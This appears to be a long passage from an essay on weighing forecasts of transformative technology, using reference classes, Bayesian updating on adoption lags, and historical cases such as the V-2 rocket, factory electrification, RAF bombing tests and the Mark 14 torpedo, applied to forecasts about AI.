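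A collection of failures cannot supply a base rate. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) compares the claims for American missile defence, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and laser weapons with the results, and finds that none of the four has been decisive. The US Navy cancelled its rail gun in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million, and Ukraine has shot down many of the hypersonic missiles that Russia has fired at it. But these cases were chosen to illustrate excessive optimism, so their success rate can't be applied to new technologies in general. The article also credits precision weapons, stealth and better surveillance with the coalition's hundred-hour ground victory over Iraq in 1991, and a list that began with those would give a quite different rate.

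A proper count would start from a fixed set of documents, such as every request to Congress between 1950 and 2000 that called a weapon revolutionary. Researchers would agree in advance on what counts as decisive, then follow up every claim, including the forgotten ones. This would take a lot of work, but it is no harder in principle than what Mullins did.

### Famous forecasters and generous marking

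Some individual forecasters appear to have done far better than these studies suggest. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, but that is an easy standard to meet. People also still check Wells's predictions because he is famous, while nobody checks those of the many forgotten writers who described the coming century.

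The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong, according to AndyHinesight, a futurist's blog. The blogger Dan Luu, who scored strictly, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. They may not have scored the same list of predictions, but a difference this large suggests that an accuracy figure means little until we know who did the scoring and by what rule.

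Graders also have to leave out forecasts they cannot check. According to Open Philanthropy, one reason is that by the time a long-range forecast falls due, nobody may still be reliably measuring the quantity it was about. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and 152 of those, or 35%, succeeded. The success rate across all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range, but a single percentage does not show this uncertainty.

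Kott and Perconti graded the predictions that forecasters made but did not count the important technologies that forecasters missed. They regard this as the most serious omission in their own study and in others. An army could prepare for every item on a list that was 76% accurate and still lose to a weapon that was not on it.

### From short-range skill to long-range skill

Since the decisive test comes late, it would help to know whether people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over 25. Tetlock and colleagues have some of the only direct evidence. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years.

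Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than other well-educated forecasters did. Events that specialists gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Forecasts of both nuclear proliferation and border changes were less accurate over longer periods, but errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders, where specialists had no advantage. An assessor could therefore check whether specialists in a technology beat outsiders on short-range questions before giving extra weight to their long-range forecasts.

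This evidence is limited, though. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and a technology that remakes an economy within fifteen years would not be one.

A good record on ordinary questions can also mislead us about rare, very large events, such as a new technology proving decisive. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, and their good record on proliferation would have led us to put more trust in a badly wrong forecast.

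Superforecasters have the same problem with AI. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the advances in AI that then happened, while the experts had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more despite their better general records.

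### Recent forecasts of AI

The same thing has happened since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was bolder than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

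The largest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

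Some evidence suggests that AI researchers' forecast dates are not very firm. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey only a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

Forecasters have continued to fall behind in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task would take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

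Nearly all these errors are in the same direction, but they are not independent. A better model scores higher in mathematics and programming and also attracts more customers, so a dozen misses may mostly reflect one underestimate of how fast the models would improve. Todd's explanation fits this. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued.

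Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This forecast was much easier, because it only required the economy to carry on as usual for a year or two, and it provides little evidence about 2040. But forecasters who underestimated the technology did not also underestimate its economic effects so far.

Not everyone underestimated the technology. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

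| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

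The forecasts of test scores were mostly close, though one was too high. Forecasts of what would happen outside the laboratory were worse and missed in both directions. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what was forecast. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the five benchmarks Epoch AI lists, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, so these respondents judged their uncertainty about test scores fairly well. They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

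The recent record is a good reason to raise the probability that a forecast AI capability will arrive on time, but a much weaker reason to raise the probability that it will transform the economy.

### A worked starting probability

Suppose someone forecasts that by 2040 AI will change society at least as much as electricity did. We can split this into two claims: that AI able to outperform leading professionals at most non-physical work will arrive by then, and that society will change that much as a result. (This leaves out the possibility that weaker AI would be enough, so the answer will be somewhat too low.)

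Albright's results provide two reference classes for estimating whether a technology will arrive. The arrival rate is 45% for all of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and 80% for those in computing and communications.

We have to count for ourselves how often new technologies have had a decisive effect, and other people would count differently. One class is the roughly 45 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list that did appear. If we generously say that two of them, business computers and cheap worldwide communication, changed society as much as electricity did, the rate is 4%. Another class is inventions that were useful in nearly every industry, such as steam power, the internal combustion engine, plastics and the computer. If steam power and the computer qualify, the rate among these four is 50%.

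| | Effect: all innovations that appeared (4%) | Effect: inventions useful in nearly every industry (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrival: all forecasts (45%)** | 2% | 23% |
| **Arrival: computing and communications (80%)** | 4% | 40% |

Changing the reference class for the technology's arrival less than doubles the starting probability, while changing the reference class for its effect multiplies it by about eleven. Yet nearly all the published research on forecast accuracy is about arrival.

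AI is a computing technology, so 80% seems the better choice for arrival. Both classes for the effect are flawed. Kahn and Wiener's list is full of things like satellite television, which nobody expected to remake the economy. The short list of widely useful inventions is biased toward successes, because those are the inventions we remember. Nuclear explosives also looked useful for many purposes in 1967, from digging to generating power, but they are not on that list. Giving the two classes equal weight produces a rate of 27% for the effect, and multiplying that by 80% gives a starting probability of about 22%.

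The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 70% chance of being at or above electricity's level by 2040. To move from the starting probability of 22% to 70%, an assessor needs evidence about eight times as likely to appear if the forecast is true as if it is false. Rapid progress in AI cannot justify most of that move by making arrival more likely, because even certain arrival by 2040 would raise the starting probability only to 27%. The rest has to come from reasons to think the capability would have a very large effect, such as a closer resemblance to steam power than to satellite television.

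## Working out when evidence is due

Years without a visible effect should lower a starting probability only if the effect ought to have appeared by then. A due date is the date by which a given piece of evidence should be visible if the forecast is right. To set one, an assessor takes the date when the technology will work and adds the lag, which is the time needed to produce it in quantity, get it to its users and let them reorganise around it.

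Adding up the periods gives only a rough date. Some periods can overlap, since a company can build a factory while its engineers are still testing the product, and the total is then too long. The date will be too early if the first users find faults that make the engineers change the design. It also depends on the kind of evidence, because production figures should change well before anyone can look for an effect on a war or on national income.

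### Two years from the first launch to London

The managers of the V-2, the world's first long-range ballistic missile, wrote down many deadlines. Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer who ran the German army's rocket programme, says in *The German V-2* (1963) that he set the requirements in March 1936. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the historian Neufeld checks that account against the programme's records. The production dates come from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, and the dates of the attack on Britain come from *The Long-Range Rocket*, another chapter of Basil Collier's official history.

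| Stage | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Requirements, March 1936 | First successful launch, 3 October 1942 | 6 years 7 months |
| Preparing production | First successful launch | First assembly, late December 1943 | 15 months |
| Raising output and fixing faults | First assembly | First rocket on London, 8 September 1944 | 8 months |
| Use against Britain | First rocket on London | Last rocket on Britain, 27 March 1945 | 6½ months |

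In September 1939, days after the war began, the army's commander-in-chief gave the programme urgent status and in return moved the date for a usable missile from 1943 to September 1941. Neufeld finds that Dornberger and his superiors accepted unrealistic deadlines because they had to sell the programme. The first rocket reached London three years after the revised date, but only about a year after the original one. This is only one case, but an assessor should probably prefer an estimate made before funding depended on it, if they can find one.

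It is also easy to count from too early a date, because a technology can seem to work before it does. A V-2 flew 190 km in October 1942, and the design seemed to work. But until August 1943 the engineers fired only over the Baltic, where they assumed that a patch of dye on the water showed where an intact missile had landed. When they began firing over land, in Poland, they found that many missiles were breaking up in the air. By Dornberger's figures for these firings, 10% fell back on the launch site, 20% exploded while climbing and 40% exploded two or three miles above the ground after an otherwise normal flight, so at most 30% arrived intact. The engineers made about 60,000 design changes between the day they thought the design was ready for mass production and the end of the war.

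Dornberger blamed much of the missile's delay on Hitler, who he said took no interest in it until July 1943. But Neufeld shows that Hitler had called the missile revolutionary in August 1941, and estimates that the struggle for priority delayed it by a few months, or perhaps a few more. Hitler's cut in the programme's steel in November 1939 mainly slowed construction of a factory for a missile that had not yet flown. If the army had finished the factory sooner, it would have produced defective rockets sooner. The due date depends on the slowest stage, which for most of these years was making the missile work.

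Production then moved to tunnels near Nordhausen, where the SS supplied concentration-camp prisoners as labour. More than 20,000 people died in the Mittelbau camp system around the plant, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain. From September 1944 the plant assembled 600 to 700 missiles a month and never reached the specified 900.

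### What 900 rockets a month could do

On 7 July 1943 Dornberger and the engineer Wernher von Braun showed Hitler a film of the successful launch, and Hitler declared that the V-2 could decide the war. Germany would not be able to fire one at London for more than a year, but the programme's staff could already work out the size of the possible effect from the planned output and the weight of the warhead.

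Sources differ on how much explosive the V-2's warhead carried. Dornberger and a history hosted by the U.S. Department of Defense give 1,650 lb, or about 750 kg. The Science Museum Group's *V2 Rocket, A4 missile* gives 1,000 kg, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* gives nearly the same. The casing may explain the difference, since the Imperial War Museums give 1,000 kg as the weight of the warhead, which would make it about three-quarters explosive. Bomb tonnages normally include the casing too, so one ton per rocket is the fairer figure for a comparison, and it is also more generous to the rocket.

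Dornberger counted 3,165 V-2s fired at targets in England and on the Continent, or 3,165 tons at one ton each. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) put the weight of Allied bombs in the European war at almost 2,700,000 tons. The rockets therefore delivered a little over 0.1% of the tonnage the Allies dropped.

Nobody could have made that comparison in 1943, but others were possible. The company that ran the tunnels was founded in September 1943 and then received a contract for 12,000 rockets, according to *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*. The Germans also knew from their own records that they had aimed 18,800 tons of high explosive at London in the major night raids of 1940–41 without making Britain give in.

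| | Tons |
|---|---|
| One month of V-2s at the planned rate | 900 |
| British bombs on Hamburg, night of 24 July 1943 | 2,300 |
| All V-2s fired at targets | 3,165 |
| One year of V-2s at the planned rate | 10,800 |
| The whole contract for V-2s | 12,000 |
| German bombs on London, major night raids of 1940–41 | 18,800 |
| RAF bombs in 1944 | 676,000 |

If the factory had met its target from the first day and every rocket had hit London, the Germans would have needed 21 months to match the bombing London had already survived. The whole contract was for less than two-thirds of the rockets they would have needed.

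Seventeen days after Hitler saw the film, the RAF dropped 2,300 tons of bombs on Hamburg in a few hours, according to History.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. That tonnage equaled about eleven weeks of planned V-2 output. The Hamburg raids alarmed the German leadership more than any others, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more like them might bring a rapid end to the war, but Germany fought on for another 21 months.

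Hitler had understood the problem of scale two years earlier. In August 1941 he told Dornberger that making a few thousand rockets a year would be unwise and that Germany would need hundreds of thousands. Planners soon found that this would take all of the country's capacity for making aircraft. They settled on 5,000 a year, and nobody told Hitler. British intelligence also judged the scale correctly, with far less information. A report of June 1943, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons, when it was about 13, but judged that production was probably small and so the bombardment would not be heavy.

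A calculation of this kind can put an upper limit on the physical damage but not on panic. By 1942 Dornberger was arguing that the rocket would cause panic and disorganisation, partly because it arrived without warning. That claim needed separate evidence, and the best available was that Londoners had put up with months of heavier bombing. When the rockets came, most people in Britain feared them less than the V-1 flying bombs of the previous summer, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*. By January 1945 London's population was growing by 10,000 a week.

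Dornberger also had a reasonable argument about cost. He put the price of a rocket at $38,000 and that of a bomber at $1,250,000, and wrote that a German bomber in 1940–41 could fly over England no more than three times before being shot down. One bomber cost as much as 33 rockets, so it would have had to carry 11 tons on each of its three flights to deliver the same weight as the rockets. On those figures the rocket was the cheaper way for Germany to bomb London. But Germany could not build enough rockets for the low cost per ton to help.

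After the war Dornberger wrote that the V-2 came at least two years too late. Two more years at the planned rate would have added 21,600 tons, about as much as was dropped in the earlier raids on London. Neufeld argues in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* that the V-2 came too early, before anyone had accurate guidance or a nuclear warhead for it. A nuclear warhead would have removed the limit. But nobody in Germany was planning one for the V-2, and a forecast about a nuclear-armed rocket would have been a different forecast, with a much later due date.

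Finally, a weapon can have an effect by making the enemy respond to it. In the second half of June 1944, RAF Bomber Command dropped 15,907 tons of bombs on sites connected with German V-weapons, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. This was five times the weight of all the V-2s ever fired. But most of this bombing was a response to the V-1, and the tonnage was about 2% of what the RAF dropped that year. The V-2 drew a smaller response because the Allies had no defence against it to spend resources on.

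### Forty years to electrify the factory

A civilian technology's effect on national productivity in a given year is likewise roughly the share of work done with it times the productivity gain in that work. If a machine doubles output but only 5% of factories have one, total output rises by about 5%. So an assessor should check how much of the economy uses the technology before looking for a national effect.

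The standard example is electric power in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, after that share had passed one half. David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in that decade.

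The delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, and factories often had several storeys to keep the shafts short. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else. The bigger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners whose old one was still sound had little reason to replace it.

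A forecast in 1885 that electricity would transform manufacturing by 1900 would have been correct except for the date. By 1900, eighteen years had passed without a visible gain in national productivity, but with under 5% of factory power electrified, there could hardly have been one. The few factories that had already switched to separate motors provided better evidence at the time.

Forty years may not be the right lag for other technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They also found that newer technologies spread faster, so a forecaster who uses that average for a technology of the 2020s will probably set the due date too late.

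### Why measured productivity can fall first

A useful technology can also make measured productivity dip before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) for general-purpose technologies, which are useful in most industries and require firms to change how they work.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys a new technology and takes ten workers off production to redesign its processes and train the others. Output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, because they count the ten workers as an input but do not count the new processes as output. Two years later the redesign is finished, and 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity has risen 28% from its low point, though the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started.

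Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are investing in assets that statisticians don't measure, and too high later, when those assets raise output but aren't counted among the inputs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this effect for research, software and computer hardware. Their corrected figure for the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one, and software accounted for much of the difference.

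They estimated the size of the hidden investment partly from stock prices, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm that has built up valuable processes and skills. This works if investors are right on average. A bubble would make hidden investment look larger than it is, so the method is least reliable when share prices have risen because investors believe the forecast being tested.

The J-curve makes it harder to set a due date, because a failing technology also produces disappointing productivity figures. Forecasters can tell the two cases apart by looking for the hidden investment. If firms are in the early part of a J-curve, their staff should be spending a lot of time on retraining and redesign, which surveys can measure. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should also say when the rise will begin, because otherwise they could count low productivity as support for the forecast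 every year.

### How long the lag is for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, but adoption in this sense takes much longer.

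Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why organisations are slow to adopt AI. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, organisations have to find out how a system behaves in real use, and tests beforehand can be badly misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Much of what workers know is also unwritten and specific to one organisation, so an AI has to learn it through use, only as fast as the organisation operates. Laws, contracts and professional rules then have to change too. A better model does not remove these obstacles, since a hospital would still need to test it.

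They also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption. In a 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, national productivity rose by about 0.1% to 0.9%. People use AI much more now, so these figures are out of date, but the calculation is easy to repeat with new ones.

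Military uses face further delays. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) that AI is an information technology and has a military effect only once someone builds it into hardware or infrastructure, such as fighter jets or pipelines. If so, much of the military delay will depend on how quickly armed forces can buy and modify equipment.

The opposing argument is that AI can shorten its own lag. Factory owners had to wait for wiring, motors and new buildings, whereas most office workers already have the computer and internet connection that AI needs. More importantly, a sufficiently capable AI could do the work of adaptation itself, because redesigning a process, connecting software systems and writing training material are all intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects a "drop-in remote worker", an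 AI that joins a company much as a new employee would, reads its documents and messages, and starts work. A company would need to reorganise no more for such a system than for a new member of staff.

New firms could also bypass the slow adaptation of old ones. If AI lets five people run a business that used to need a hundred, customers can switch to it without waiting for its older rivals to change.

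The argument is strongest for AI research. The companies that develop AI are also its first users, much of their product is code, and they can often test that code within hours. They have a strong incentive to use new models in their own work and don't need a regulator's permission to do so. If AI speeds up their research, better models will arrive sooner, including models that are easier for other firms to adopt. How much AI has sped up research so far has to be measured separately. Sceptics can reply that research also needs large experiments on scarce computers, and that writing code faster doesn't shorten those experiments. They can add that faster research doesn't make hospitals change their procedures any faster.

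The main dispute is therefore about what makes adoption slow. If it is slow mostly because it needs skilled labour, AI can supply more of that labour and the lag will shrink. If it is slow mostly because building trust, settling legal responsibility and running real-world trials take time, the lag will stay long however good the models become. Both probably matter, in proportions that differ by industry. Hospitals, for example, face many more legal barriers than software companies.

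### What the 2026 figures can tell us

National statistics have done little to settle this dispute so far. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is modest because much of the money goes on imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP. It rises to about 0.6% with the extra spending that came with higher share prices. Furman called the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

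The 0.3% is also only evidence that the production stage is going ahead, not that AI will transform the economy. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it, just as the rocket programme's building sites employed thousands of workers before any V-2 had flown. Evidence on whether AI is transforming the economy would be in productivity.

Most American firms still use AI only lightly, as Carollo and colleagues found, and this limits any national gain. Detailed studies of employment have mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found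 practically no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The Danish result covers workers of all ages, so it could obscure a fall in the hiring of the youngest. If AI starts to replace office workers, employers will probably stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, so the employment of young workers should be among the first figures to fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small national effects in 2026, because adoption takes decades. Aschenbrenner would too. He argued that companies would still be struggling to make full use of earlier, more awkward systems when the drop-in worker arrived, so the economic gains could come rather suddenly. Both sides can therefore accept all of Furman's numbers without changing their minds.

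The two sides disagree about what should happen after a large improvement in the models. If adoption is slow because it takes labour that AI can supply, each generation of models should pass from first trials to routine use faster than the one before, and the difference should be visible within a year or two. If institutions slow it down, that interval should stay about the same while test scores go up. An assessor could track the interval in a few industries, such as software, accounting and hospital care. This evidence is due long before a change in national growth, and each side can say now what it expects.

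### How much a missing effect proves

Once a forecaster has stated a lag, there is a formula for how far silence should lower the probability. Let p be the probability that the forecast is true before anyone looks for the effect. Let F(t) be the probability that, if the forecast is true, the effect would have appeared by time t. If the forecast is true, the chance of having seen nothing by then is 1 − F(t). If the forecast is false, the chance of having seen nothing is 1, assuming that nobody mistakes something else for the effect. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

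probability after silence = p(1 − F(t)) / (p(1 − F(t)) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50% and four years have passed with no effect. The simplest assumption is that the lag is exponentially distributed, so an effect that has not yet appeared always has the same chance of appearing in the next year. With a median lag of two years, a true forecast's effect has a 75% chance of appearing within four years, so the chance of seeing nothing by then is 25%. The formula then gives a probability of 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5), or 20%, that the forecast is true.

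| Median lag | Chance of four silent years if the forecast is true | Probability after four silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 20% |
| 10 years | 76% | 43% |
| 20 years | 87% | 47% |

After the same four years, one forecaster's confidence should therefore fall from 50% to 20%, and another's only to 47%. The public has also had ChatGPT for about four years, since OpenAI released it in November 2022. Someone who said then that chatbots would probably transform the economy within two years should have lost most of their confidence by now, but a forecast of twenty years has hardly been tested.

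The exponential assumption is often too simple because it allows some chance of an effect in the first month, while a technology that needs new factories can't have one for years. During those years F(t) is zero, so the absence of an effect is not evidence against the forecast. The date from which the wait is measured matters in the same way. A forecaster who expects the effect to come from a drop-in worker can fairly say that the wait has not begun if no such system is on sale, but only if they have also said how everyone will recognise one.

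Forecasters will often be unsure of the lag, and the formula can allow for this. Suppose a forecaster thinks median lags of two and twenty years are equally likely. If the forecast is true, the chance of four years without evidence is the average of 25% and 87%, or 56%, so the probability of the forecast falls from 50% to 36%. The chance that the longer lag is the right one, if the forecast is true, rises from 50% to 78%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a longer lag after a disappointment, as long as they also lower the probability of the forecast as a whole.

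Suppose a forecaster starts with a median lag of two years and switches to twenty after four years with no sign of the effect. The switch raises the probability that the forecast is right from 20% back up to 47% without any new evidence that the effect is coming, and the forecaster could switch again later. The new median lag is five times as long as the wait so far. A forecaster who keeps that ratio, by claiming a median of 200 years after a wait of forty and 2,000 after a wait of four hundred, will get 47% every time. Forecasters therefore have to write down the lag, its spread and the event that starts the clock before the waiting begins.

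## Testing parts early with exercises, small wars, benchmarks and trials

While the decisive test is still years away, an assessor can look for partial tests. Armed forces hold exercises and fight small wars. AI developers run their models through sets of test problems, and researchers time people working with and without AI. Four questions help to decide how much such a result is worth:

1. Could the test have failed?
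2. Did it include an opponent who adapts?
3. Did it match the conditions of real use?
4. Did someone without a stake in the result grade it?

Suppose an assessor gives a new weapon a 50% chance of working, and 90% of weapons that work would pass a certain trial. If 80% of weapons that don't work would also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 53% (0.45 / 0.85). If only 20% of them would pass, it raises the probability to 82% (0.45 / 0.55). A weapon that doesn't work is more likely to pass if the trial has no opponent, easy conditions or a friendly grader. A trial with some of these weaknesses can still be useful. For example, testing whether an engine starts doesn't require an opponent.

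### The RAF's exercises and its colonial bombing

Between 1927 and 1935 the RAF held a series of large exercises, usually with the stated aim of testing Britain's air defences. The Air Staff thought the best defence was to bomb the enemy's bases and cities, and Robertson writes that most of the exercises were really meant to test the RAF's ability to bomb them. The staff took the results as evidence for its theory, although the exercises had many design faults. Robertson thinks small trials of one tactic or one piece of equipment usually teach more than mock battles, which armed forces tend to design to confirm a theory.

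In the earlier exercises the attacking bombers had to fly to a pre-arranged timetable, so the two sides had little chance to outwit each other. Counting how many bombers got past the fighters also did not show whether the crews could have found and hit a factory in the dark. The official historians found that the RAF neglected such practical problems until two years before the war, and even then made no real attempt to solve them with more realistic exercises.

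The exercises had some value. In 1933 bombers usually got through, because radar did not exist and the defenders had no reliable way to intercept them. That result was correct at the time but out of date by 1940. The historian David Jordan argues that the RAF developed its air defences carefully throughout the interwar years, and that by 1939 they were the most effective in the world. The exercises had tested the defenders' reporting and control arrangements, so they may have helped the fighters more than the bombers.

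Bombing tribesmen in the empire was a more realistic test in one way, because the bombs and targets were real. The bombing could also have failed, if the tribesmen had fought on. It was a reasonable test of whether aircraft could police a territory more cheaply than troops, and Robertson accepts that they did. It also let crews try out equipment and bombing methods. But the tribesmen could not shoot back effectively, and the RAF, which needed successes to stay independent, judged the results itself.

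Colonial policing supplied nearly all of the RAF's operational experience in peacetime, and almost all of its later senior officers took part in it at some point. Howard's warning that a small war gives only a doubtful "fix" applies here, because the RAF had little else to learn from.

### What the cameras showed in 1941

Early in the Second World War, RAF crews who bombed Germany at night reported whether they had attacked their targets. In the summer of 1941 the RAF told the Cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets, according to War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids*.

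Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground during the attack. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, an economist on his staff, to examine about 650 of these photographs from 100 raids in June and July 1941. The Butt Report, finished on 18 August, counted an aircraft as having reached its target if it came anywhere within five miles, an area of nearly 80 square miles.

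| Aircraft recorded as attacking their target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Targets in Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

(Some accounts give an overall figure of one in five. That is the share of all aircraft sent out, including those whose crews did not claim to have attacked.)

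Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, objected that the weather had been very poor in those months and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. Both points were fair, but bombers would often have to fly in bad weather. Later evidence also supported Butt. Postwar studies found that 49% of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country. In April 1942, eight months after the report, bombing photographs still rarely showed the target, according to an official history published by the Government of Canada.

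The report tested whether bombers reached the right place. It left open whether accurate bombing would have made Germany give in. Its main advantage over the crews' own reports was that it used photographs, which the crews' hopes could not affect, and that the man who studied them did not work for the RAF. The RAF could have learned much of this in peacetime by sending crews across Britain on moonless nights and checking where they ended up.

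### A torpedo that passed its trials

The US Navy tested its Mark 14 submarine torpedo extensively before the Second World War, at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, but in combat the torpedo ran too deep, exploded too early or failed to explode at all. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, explains why in *Torpedoes*, a chapter of its history of the war.

The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crews set it. Its depth control and the recorder that engineers at Newport used to check its depth both relied on water pressure. Both instruments sat where the pressure was misleading, so they erred in the same way and their readings agreed. The engineers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, but the nets drifted in the current. When the two methods disagreed, the engineers believed the recorder.

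The test conditions also hid the fault. Newport wanted its torpedoes back, so it fitted them with practice heads that made them float at the end of a run. The Bureau later increased the explosive in the real warhead from 507 to 668 pounds, so the practice heads no longer matched it. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either one, and nobody checked how far under they went. In 1938, destroyers off California found that half their torpedoes malfunctioned. Many came up covered in mud from the sea floor, 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate mostly blamed poor maintenance or rough handling.

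The torpedo's magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's hull, where ships have no armour. In May 1926 it sank an old submarine. The Bureau's history records a success with the first shot, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live shots, only one of which exploded. The Navy did not test the exploder with a live warhead against another ship before the war. It ran most of its other tests at one magnetic latitude, although the exploder depended on the Earth's magnetic field, which varies from place to place. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of premature explosions in about a week, and reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly.

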